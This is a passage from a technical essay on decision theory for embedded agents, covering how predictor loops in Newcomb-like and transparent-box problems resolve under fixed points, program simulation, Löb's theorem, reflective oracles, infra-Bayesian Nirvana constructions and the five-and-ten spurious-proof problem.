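One way to handle this mutual dependence is to treat "no answer yet" as a value, written ⊥. Hedges does this in an extension of open games called computable open games, in which a player's later action may affect what it observed earlier. Every set of moves includes ⊥, and all players start there. They then repeatedly update their moves, each using the others' latest moves. A player may answer before it has any information, but it can't change that answer when information arrives. Updating can therefore only replace ⊥ with real moves, and it settles on the least fixed point, the consistent outcome that contains the least information.

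Hedges uses matching pennies as an example. Two players each choose a or b. If the choices match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed. If either choice is ⊥, neither player gets a payoff, which both consider worse than getting 0. Both would prefer to move second, and in this version each can choose a strategy that depends on the other's move. Hedges calls this arrangement "causally absurd".

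| First player | Second player | Result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | always b | a and b | no, because the first would switch to b |
| copies the second | always a | a and a | yes |
| copies the second | does the opposite of the first | ⊥ and ⊥ | no, because each would rather commit |

In the second row, the second player chooses a without waiting, and the first player copies it. The second player gets 0 but can't do better, since the first player would copy b as well. In the third row, each player waits for the other, and the play deadlocks. Either player would do better to move first and accept a payoff of 0.

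Players can deadlock even when their strategies don't contradict each other. If each player copied the other, "a and a" and "b and b" would both be consistent, but the players would still start at ⊥ and stay there. In the transparent-box problem, the conformist, who has two consistent outcomes, therefore ends with ⊥, as does the contrarian, who has none.

Even an agent that always takes one box deadlocks if it looks at the box before it answers. If it answers without looking, it receives $1,000,000. The table of four policies puts both versions in the same row because it doesn't record whether the agent looks first. Ordinary composition of strategies also produces ⊥ for the agent that looks first if the predictor works by calling the agent. The agent requests the contents of the box, the predictor calls a copy of the agent to find out what they should be, the copy requests the contents of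 its own box, and so on forever.

### Simulation with an exit

The same regress affects programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by running each other. A FairBot is a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. The simplest FairBot predicts what its opponent will do by simulating it. When two of these programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever halts.

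Caspar Oesterheld published a fix in 2019, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action. The probability that a chain of simulations contains more than n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies this, so the two players always cooperate.

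The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and ε at 1%, a program that always defects against it averages $11,000, which is more than the $1,000 from mutual defection but far less than the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation.

The action the programs take unconditionally determines which fixed point they reach. If they defected unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise copied each other, they would always defect.

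A predictor can use the same method with the transparent box. With probability ε it fills the box at once. Otherwise it simulates the agent in front of a box that a simulated predictor of the same kind has prepared, and fills the real box if the simulated agent takes one. For the conformist, the innermost box is full, so every other box is full too, and the conformist receives $1,000,000. For the contrarian, full and empty boxes alternate along the chain. The probability q that the real box is full satisfies

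q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q),  so  q = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε at 1%, q is just over one half, and the contrarian averages about $503,000. The simulated and real contrarians are equally likely to take one box, but the box still shows the wrong prediction every time.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For small ε this is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates so that they run fewer levels. In equilibrium, these programs can reach any combination of payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than the others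 could limit it to. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach all of these combinations.

### Proof search and Löb's theorem

A program can also base its choice on a proof about its opponent. The FairBot that Barasz and colleagues study cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs, proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots seem to face the same regress, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. In a version with a limit on proof length, they cooperate if the limit is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in this version, around 95% guessed that the search would reach the limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

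The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P be the statement that P has a proof in the system. Löb's theorem is that

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular statement P only if it can also prove P itself. The condition is therefore harder to meet than it looks, even though it seems obvious that a statement with a proof is true. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text.

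1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → P.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has one too. The system can also verify the proof of Ψ, so □Ψ has a proof. Combining these gives a proof of P, so □P is true.
3. By the theorem's condition, □P implies P. Steps 2 and 3 together therefore prove □Ψ → P.
4. This is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof. It follows that □Ψ is true, and therefore P.

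Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. From the two programs' definitions, the system can prove

□B → A  and  □A → B.

A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B, and these would make both programs cooperate. The system can therefore prove

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, the proof system proves that both FairBots cooperate, so each finds a proof that the other cooperates and then cooperates itself. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots, unlike CliqueBots, cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

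Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adapted the theorem to programs that have to stop searching. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the permitted length f(k) grows fast enough. In an efficient proof system, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Roughly, this works because a general proof can be applied to a particular k by writing k down, which takes only as many characters as k has digits.

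DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot of this kind. It searches all proofs of up to k characters. Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, but Levine notes that finding an explicit threshold is still an open problem.

Critch also uses the two programs to question causal decision theory, which favours defection here, as it does between twins. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, because a FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

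### What the program searches for

Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which looks friendlier because it cooperates by default. Yet two CupodBots with a large enough k both defect, by the same argument as for DupocBot with "defect" in place of "cooperate". In both pairs, each program copies what it can prove about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent, but each pair reaches the outcome that its programs try to prove.

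Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for every k in a particular proof system. Its axioms treat the symbols for the two actions alike, so exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, so the two programs must play opposite actions when they meet. Because the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

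DupocBot defects against CupodBot, and CupodBot cooperates. Both searches fail, so each program takes its default action without having predicted the other's. If each had correctly predicted the other and copied it, their actions would have matched.

The transparent box shows how much the default can matter. Suppose that the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take only one box.

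- For the conformist, a proof of one-boxing would fill the box, and the full box would make the conformist take one. This is the condition □P → P, so by Löb's theorem a long enough search finds a proof. The conformist receives $1,000,000.
- For the contrarian, a proof of one-boxing would also fill the box, and the contrarian would then take both. The proof would have a false conclusion, so in a sound system it doesn't exist. The box stays empty, and the contrarian takes it and receives nothing.

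Now suppose the predictor fills the box unless it finds a proof that the agent will take both boxes. By the same reasoning, it finds such a proof for the conformist, who receives $1,000. It finds none for the contrarian, who takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. Both predictors search for proofs in the same sound system, but they treat a failed search differently.

### Predictions that arrive a step later

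Another way to break the circle is to delay the prediction. Programming languages with guarded recursion have a type ▷A, read "later A", for a value of type A that becomes available one step from now. A program may refer to its own result only through this type, so each step can use only the results of earlier steps. Given a function f from ▷A to A, there is exactly one value x with

x = f(later x).

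The function computes the first step of x from no information, the second step from the first, and so on.

The type has a logical counterpart. If A is a statement that can be true or false at each step, then ▷A is true at a step if A was true at the step before, and it is automatically true at the first step. The rule for recursion becomes

if ▷A → A holds at every step, then A holds at every step,

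which has the same form as Löb's theorem. Here, though, the proof is ordinary induction. A holds at the first step because ▷A does, and each later step follows from the one before.

Guarded recursion only partly resembles provability. A always implies ▷A ("A is available later"), because what is available now stays available, but A doesn't always imply □A ("A is provable"), because some true statements have no proof. A delayed value is also certain to arrive, whereas a proof search may find nothing, so guarded recursion has no counterpart to the default action DupocBot takes when its search fails.

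For a single yes-or-no choice, guarded recursion permits neither the conformist nor the contrarian. The policy is a function from ▷Bool to Bool, where Bool is the type of truth values. It has to give its answer at the first step, before any prediction is available, and later steps can't change that answer, so the function must be constant. Guarded recursion therefore excludes policies that vary with the display, whereas the earlier proof restricted the display itself, which could not vary with the act.

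Both agents can exist if the choice is repeated. Suppose they face the boxes every day, the box is full on the first day, and each later prediction is the previous day's choice. The conformist takes one box every day and always finds it full. The contrarian takes both boxes on the first day, when the box is full, takes only the empty box on the second, finds a full one on the third, and so averages $500,500 a day. Every policy now has a unique outcome, but only because the "prediction" has become a record of the past, and it is wrong about the contrarian every day.

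### Randomised predictions

In games where players try to outguess each other, such as matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, a player who can be predicted loses. Game theory's standard solution is an equilibrium in which the players choose at random. *Embedded Agency* compares such games to the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is not true".

A reflective oracle, which applies the same idea to programs, is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists for all machines of this kind. By querying the oracle with different values of p, a machine can estimate the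 probability that another machine outputs 1 to any precision.

Meulemans and colleagues consider a test case in which a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½. The machine then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again. The only solution is for the oracle to answer yes with probability ½. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

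In the transparent-box problem, suppose the predictor asks the oracle whether the agent takes one box with probability greater than ½, and fills the box if the answer is yes. The contrarian finds the box full half the time and averages $500,500. As with grounded simulation, the predictor has the right probability but predicts wrongly every time. The conformist takes one box exactly as often as the oracle answers yes, which is consistent if the oracle answers yes always, never, or half the time. All three oracles satisfy the definition, so it doesn't determine what the conformist receives.

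Reflective oracles also solve the problem of agents that leave each other out of their lists of possible opponents. Game theorists have called this the grain of truth problem since 1993. Solving it requires a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a class, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs over the class. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. This also holds in games they don't know if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting as if it were true.

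All of these strategies are limit-computable, which means that a real computer can approximate them with a series of guesses that approaches the correct value, but it may never be able to tell how close a guess is. The players must also share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The choice between fixed points is therefore part of the oracle and doesn't follow from the players' reasoning.

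### One loop, several outcomes

The table shows what the two agents receive from the transparent box under each method.

| How the loop gets its outcome | Conformist: "I act as you predict" | Contrarian: "I act against your prediction" |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct prediction | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | no outcome |
| Least fixed point | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Simulation without an exit | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Simulation, with a 1% chance of filling the box at once | $1,000,000 | about $503,000 on average |
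| Fill the box only after a proof of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Fill the box unless there is a proof of two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Repeat the previous day's choice, starting with a full box | $1,000,000 a day | $500,500 a day on average |
| Reflective oracle | $1,000,000, $500,500 or $1,000 on average, depending on the oracle | $500,500 on average |

The agents' two policies, the possible displays and the possible choices are the same in every row. Yet the conformist can do a thousand times better under one method than under another, and the contrarian's payoff can range from nothing to more than the conformist ever gets. The rules of the game list the permitted moves but don't determine which row applies. A modeller can tell which row applies by knowing how the particular predictor works, but not from a description such as "a reliable predictor". For the contrarian, no reliable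 predictor of this kind exists.

An agent that takes only the large box, without looking at it first, receives $1,000,000 in every row. The methods give different results for agents that wait for the prediction before they choose.

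## Environments whose rules depend on the agent's whole policy

The transparent box causes trouble when the predictor has to respond to an act that depends on its own response. A modeller can avoid this circle by letting the environment respond to the agent's policy, which exists before play begins. In Hutter's two-tape model, the environment's rule q computes each perception xₖ from the actions so far, y₁ … yₖ. A policy-dependent environment takes the policy π as a further input:

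xₖ = q(π, y₁ … yₖ).

For any particular π, a policy-dependent environment is an ordinary counter-strategy. The environment as a whole is a function from strategies to counter-strategies, so replacing the agent can also change the rule by which the environment responds. For example, a predictor might fill a transparent box if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. This rule depends on a single entry of π.

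### Newcomblike decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Newcomblike decision processes, in which these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

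Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose makers compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks well worth the extra travel time. The makers then sell cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of these cars, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test didn't reveal these effects because it measured careful acts only under a mixed policy.

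The same difference appears in their version of Newcomb's problem, where the small box holds 5 and the large box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the large box with that same probability. One-boxing then yields 10p on average and two-boxing yields 10p + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 for any given p. But the average reward of the whole policy is

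p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Many learning algorithms compare actions while p stays the same. A value-based learner estimates the reward for each action from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available when the environment responds to that policy. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is two-boxing, so a learner that keeps trying both actions can settle only on an average reward of 5, half of what it could get. If it stops trying two-boxing early enough, it may settle on one-boxing, but only because it never learns that two-boxing would give a higher reward.

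Sometimes the ratifiable policy is also the best one, as in Death in Damascus. In this problem, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of any random choice. An agent that always picks the same city always dies, while one that picks each city with probability ½ survives half the time. Equal mixing is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a common type of learner takes the action that looks best except for occasional random trials. It never mixes equally, so it can't settle on any policy.

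A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response changes continuously with the agent's probabilities. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which several kinds of learners almost surely never reach a ratifiable policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to choose each action equally often, and when learners come close to this policy, their experience moves them away from it. The researchers also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Some learners kept switching between the three moves, in longer and longer cycles.

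A Newcomblike decision process describes how the environment depends on the agent's policy, but not why. The dependence can be causal, as when other drivers learn a car's reputation from its past behaviour. It can also be logical, as when a predictor computes what the agent's program would do. Both cases can have the same reward function.

### Games indexed by a strategy

In some programming languages, a type can depend on a value, as when the type of valid days depends on the year. *Games for Dependent Types* (Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Vákár, 2015) gives a game semantics for such types, in which the rules of a game B depend on the strategy played in another game A. For each strategy τ on A there is a game B(τ), and all these games are parts of one larger game.

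Suppose we number the days of a year from 0, so that an ordinary year has days 0 to 364 and a leap year also has day 365. A program receives a year and must return a day in that year. Opponent supplies the year by playing τ in A, and Player has to return a day that B(τ) permits. The difficulty is that τ is a complete strategy, while Player sees only the moves made so far, which may fit many strategies. Abramsky and colleagues solve this with different rules for the two sides:

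- Opponent may make a move if at least one strategy that still fits the play permits it.
- Player may make a move only if every strategy that still fits the play permits it.

Player can answer 364 at once, because every year has that day. To answer 365, Player must first request the year and receive a leap year such as 1984. If Player could answer 365 without asking, connecting the program to the year 1983 would produce a day that doesn't exist. Opponent can also reveal the year indirectly. In a variant where Opponent supplies a day of the unnamed year and Player has to return one, Player can safely copy Opponent's day, even if it is 365.

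Opponent can also break the rules, for instance by answering 1984 to one request for the year and 1983 to the next. No strategy in this model is consistent with both answers, so from then on Player may make any move in the larger game. Similarly, in an assume-guarantee specification, the system no longer has to meet its guarantees once the environment violates an assumption.

Newcomb's problem fits this format if the predictor is Player, the agent is its input and the contents of the box are its output. The only legal output is "full" if the agent one-boxes and "empty" if it two-boxes. Neither output is legal for every agent, so the predictor can't choose one at the start of play. It has to ask the agent what it would choose, which is the first call in the two-call program. The rules refer to the agent's whole strategy, but the predictor can follow them only by using moves to learn the relevant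 part.

### Two kinds of dependence in strategy logic

Strategy logic is a formal language for stating properties of systems with several agents. It can express statements such as "for every strategy σ of the agent, there is a strategy τ of the predictor such that the box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box". Whether this statement is true depends on how much of σ the predictor's strategy may take into account.

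In the classic semantics, τ may depend on all of σ, including choices the agent has yet to make. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) introduced an alternative, elementary semantics, in which what τ does after a history may depend only on what σ does along that history.

For agents that can't see into the box, the statement about Newcomb's predictor is true in the classic semantics, because τ can fill the box exactly when σ is going to one-box. It is false in the elementary semantics, because the predictor moves before the agent has done anything τ could depend on. With a transparent box it is false in both, because the contrarian takes both boxes if it sees a full box and one-boxes if it sees an empty one. Omega in counterfactual mugging also requires the classic semantics, because its payment after heads depends on what σ does after tails, in a different history.

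In *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017) study several such kinds of dependence and prove that some statements are true under one kind and false under another. Checking a statement in the full logic can take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If strategies may depend only on past observations, a computer can check a large class of statements in doubly exponential time.

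In this notation, a worst-case guarantee has the form "there is a σ that wins against every τ". This covers every τ designed with full knowledge of σ and every τ that ignores σ, including the one that leaves the box empty even for a one-boxer. A modeller who wants to justify one-boxing by worst-case reasoning has to exclude the τ that ignore σ.

### The Nirvana construction

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, offers a way to do this. It was originally meant for agents too small to include the true environment among their hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory can describe part of the world, such as "every second bit is 0", and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward over the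 set is highest. Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, who knows the agent's policy.

The environments in such a set respond only to the agent's moves. The Nirvana construction uses them to represent a predictor, as follows.

1. Start with a policy-dependent environment q(π, y₁ … yₖ).
2. For each policy π′ that the agent might have, put π′ permanently in the place of π. This gives an ordinary environment with a hard-coded prediction.
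3. Add a rule that if the agent ever acts differently from π′, it enters "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward.
4. Put all these environments in one set, and rate each policy by its worst result.

Newcomb's problem has two hard-coded predictions.

| | Hard-coded prediction: one box (full) | Hard-coded prediction: both boxes (empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
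| Take both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes one box, whereas worst-case reasoning about the original payoffs favoured taking both. The two infinite entries replace $0 and $1,001,000, the payoffs when the prediction is wrong. Because an infinite reward doesn't affect the minimum of its row, the replacement has the same effect as deleting these two entries, which the operations on Cartesian frames couldn't do.

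The agent never receives the infinite reward. If a real predictor is wrong about a one-boxing agent, the agent finds an empty box and gets nothing, so the worst case of $1,000,000 is guaranteed only if the prediction is accurate.

The construction also requires deterministic policies. An agent that chose at random would have some chance of contradicting either hard-coded prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both columns. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat any coin the agent uses as part of the environment, which may be able to predict how the coin lands.

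The modeller must still supply q. If they treat the parasite as a predictor and hard-code "pets the kitten" into the environment where the agent is infected, the same four steps lead the agent to avoid kittens for no benefit.

### Why the agent can't aim for Nirvana

The construction closely resembles the specification "if the prediction is accurate, receive at least $1,000,000". Both count a wrong prediction as a success for the agent. A system can satisfy such specifications by making their assumption false, which is a known defect, so one might expect an infra-Bayesian agent to seek infinite reward by proving the predictor wrong.

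The agent can't guarantee that it will reach Nirvana, because the set contains an environment hard-coded to predict each policy, and the minimum over environments is taken after the agent chooses its policy. In the environment that predicts its policy correctly, the agent never reaches Nirvana. The theory requires every hypothesis to contain, for each policy, a case in which the agent doesn't reach Nirvana.

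The old defect returns if a modeller ignores this condition. If the set contains only the environment that predicts one-boxing, the worst-case reward for taking both boxes is infinite, so the agent takes both.

The transparent box can lead to a less obvious violation. Suppose one environment shows a full box and predicts that the agent will take one, and the other shows an empty box and predicts that it will take both. The contrarian contradicts both predictions, so its worst case is infinite. The agent would therefore choose to be a contrarian, meeting the specification by making the assumption false.

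### Counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed

An agent that learns also has to update its hypotheses, and ordinary Bayesian updating discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. In counterfactual mugging, this would make the agent refuse to pay after tails, because the $10,000 was available only after heads.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of the expected reward from histories that the agent's observations rule out. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), each hypothesis consists of pairs (m, b), where m gives weights to histories, like a probability distribution, and b is an amount of reward that no longer depends on what happens next. When the agent makes an observation, the update removes the histories that don't fit it from m and adds their expected reward to b.

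Suppose the coin lands tails. The heads branch adds ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 to b if the hard-coded prediction is that the agent pays, and nothing if the prediction is that it refuses. The tails branch keeps its weight of ½.

| After tails | Hard-coded prediction: pays | Hard-coded prediction: refuses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | $5,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Refuse | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

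The agent pays, and the two worst cases match the policies' average payoffs before the toss. The full update also rescales the numbers, but this doesn't affect the comparison. This agreement between earlier and later evaluations, called dynamic consistency, holds for infra-Bayesian updates in general.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

A belief function assigns to each policy the set of probability distributions over histories that the agent considers possible under that policy. In the theory, belief functions fall into three classes according to how this set may change with the policy.

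- A belief function is causal if it comes from a set of ordinary environments. To find what is possible under a policy, one runs the policy in each environment and collects the results.
- A belief function is pseudocausal if it satisfies a weaker condition. Suppose a distribution is possible under π, and π′ could also have produced every history that has a chance of occurring in it. The distribution must then be possible under π′ too.
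- An acausal belief function doesn't have to meet either condition.

Without Nirvana, causal belief functions can't express Newcomb's problem, because an ordinary environment treats one-boxers and two-boxers alike when it fills the box.

The problem is pseudocausal, however, because each history includes the agent's choice. No history fits both a one-boxer and a two-boxer, so the condition is met automatically. Counterfactual mugging is also pseudocausal, because the coin lands tails half the time and the agent then shows whether it pays. Adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, so the agent can treat the predictor as a set of ordinary environments.

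Pseudocausal belief functions can't express dependence on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The transparent box problem with a perfect predictor has this kind of dependence if the predictor fills the box for agents that would take only one box on seeing it full. An agent that always takes both boxes finds an empty box and takes both. The conformist would also take both if it found an empty box, so pseudocausality requires this outcome to be possible for the conformist, even though the predictor always fills the box for it.

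The Nirvana construction then gives the wrong ratings:

| Agent's policy | Hard-coded: always one | Hard-coded: conformist | Hard-coded: always both | Hard-coded: contrarian | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $0 | $0 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | ∞ | $1,000 |
| Always both | ∞ | ∞ | $1,000 | ∞ | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

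The conformist gets a rating of only $1,000 because one environment wrongly predicts that it always takes both. The box in that environment is empty, so the conformist takes both as predicted, and its behavior with a full box is never tested. It ties with the agent that always takes both. The agent that always takes one ranks below them, although the real predictor would give it $1,000,000.

A small chance of error by the predictor solves the problem. Suppose it does the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time. Every agent might then see either a full or an empty box, so any wrong hard-coded policy leads to Nirvana with some probability, which makes the expected reward infinite. Only the correct hard-coded policy affects the worst case. The worst-case expected reward is $990,010 for the conformist, $990,000 for the agent that always takes one box, $11,000 for the agent that always takes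 both boxes and $10,010 for the contrarian.

This repair shows why the reward in Nirvana has to be infinite. With a 1% error rate, a finite reward would have to be about $99 million for the adversary to do better by predicting the conformist correctly than by predicting that it always takes both. With an error rate of one in a million, it would have to be about $1 trillion. In another version of the theory, Nirvana is worth only the maximum ordinary reward at every later step. This version is mathematically neater but can't handle predictions about situations that are very unlikely or very far in the future.

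An agent can also use an acausal belief function without turning it into a set of environments. It then rates each policy by the outcomes listed for that policy, so the conformist and the agent that always takes one box both get $1,000,000, even with a perfect predictor. If there is a single policy-dependent environment, the agent makes the same choices as one that uses updateless decision theory.

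Even acausal belief functions must satisfy a continuity condition, which says that changes to the policy in the distant future can have only a small effect on what happens now. If the agent faces the boxes every day, a predictor can fill today's box on the condition that the agent will one-box for the next 100 days, but not on the condition that it will one-box forever. The larger limitation is that the agent must start with a description of what would happen under every policy.

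### An infra-Bayesian agent facing Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner for simple problems in which the state never changes, and tested it on Newcomb's problem. In their version, the small box holds 1 and the large box holds either 10 or nothing.

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 10 | 0 |
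| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor reads p but can't foresee the agent's random draw. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

g = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

This equals α for an agent that always one-boxes and 1 − α for one that never does. The large box contributes 10g on average whatever the agent takes, and the small box adds 1 whenever the agent takes both. The average reward is therefore

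10g + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The effect of p depends on the sign of 20α − 11, which is zero when α = 0.55. Above this accuracy the agent should always one-box, for an average of 10α, and below it always two-box, for an average of 11 − 10α. At 0.55 every policy averages 5.5.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at 0.55 and earned the best possible average both below and above that threshold. Evidential decision theory also one-boxes here, but Aryal and colleagues conclude that infra-Bayesian decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, picks the best action "for the correct reason".

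The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than this suggests. The agent's model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues state that there was nothing to learn. The agent computed the average reward for a range of values of p and chose the value with the highest average. It didn't need the Nirvana construction, because the formula above already made its beliefs depend on p. It also had no worst case to find, because the predictor's accuracy was known. Any agent that used the same formula to choose between policies would have switched at 0.55.

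The agent did learn in another experiment, but the environment there didn't depend on its policy. It chose between two slot machines, and in "risky" worlds the machine that paid out more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky fell short of the best policy by a median of about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median shortfall was 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian agent's was about 40 because it prepared for the worst.

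To learn how an environment depends on its policy, an agent has to vary the policy and not just its actions. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxed every day for a month and then two-boxed every day for the next would get an average reward of 10 in the first month and 5 in the second, provided that the predictor kept up with the change. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and usually end up with the best policy they consider. But the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If agent and environment exchange one bit each for ten rounds and the agent moves first, it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies and can try only a tiny fraction of them. Bell and colleagues also mention methods that learn to predict the reward from a description of the policy. These could in principle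 cover policies the agent has never tried, though they consider it an open question how practical this is.

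## Reasoning from inside about what one would do

A modeller can find the best strategy for a game by trying strategies in turn and comparing their payoffs. Each strategy is well defined and has a definite result, so the modeller never has to suppose anything contradictory. All the models of predictors so far have relied on this method, since they specify what happens when someone outside the game replaces one agent with another.

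An embedded agent can't use this method on itself, because it is one particular program. If the program is deterministic, its answer to "boxes?" is a mathematical fact, even if the agent hasn't worked it out yet. An agent that asks what would happen if it answered differently may therefore be asking about an impossible case. In an online version of *Embedded Agency* for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Demski and Garrabrant note that anyone who can try different agents in a decision problem has already done most of the work by dividing the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it.

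### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The world's program returns whatever the agent outputs, so U = A. Nobody predicts the agent, and there is no second copy of it. A modeller can see immediately that the strategy "10" is better than the strategy "5".

Now suppose the agent knows its own program and the world's, and uses this knowledge to decide. It could compare the money it expects given each action. But if it has already worked out that it will take the $10, then P(A = 5) = 0, and

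P(U = 5 | A = 5) = P(U = 5 and A = 5) / P(A = 5) = 0/0.

The agent could instead look for proofs. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent with roughly this program, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

```
search for a proof that, for some x greater than y,
    (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
if the search finds one, take the $5
otherwise, take the $10
```

The arrow is the logician's "if … then", which is true whenever its first part is false. One would expect the search to fail, since taking the $5 doesn't bring in more money. But a long enough search succeeds, because of Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement

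(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose P has a proof. The search then finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, so the agent takes the $5.
2. Since U = A, the agent ends up with $5, and the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. This makes the second half of P true as well, and it would be true with any other number in place of 0.
4. These steps use only the texts of the two programs, so the proof system can carry them out and prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.

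The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although every step is valid and P is true. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, so it is a mistake to use that statement to work out what the agent would get if it did. Further thought doesn't help the agent, because it has no false belief to correct.

### When spurious proofs arise

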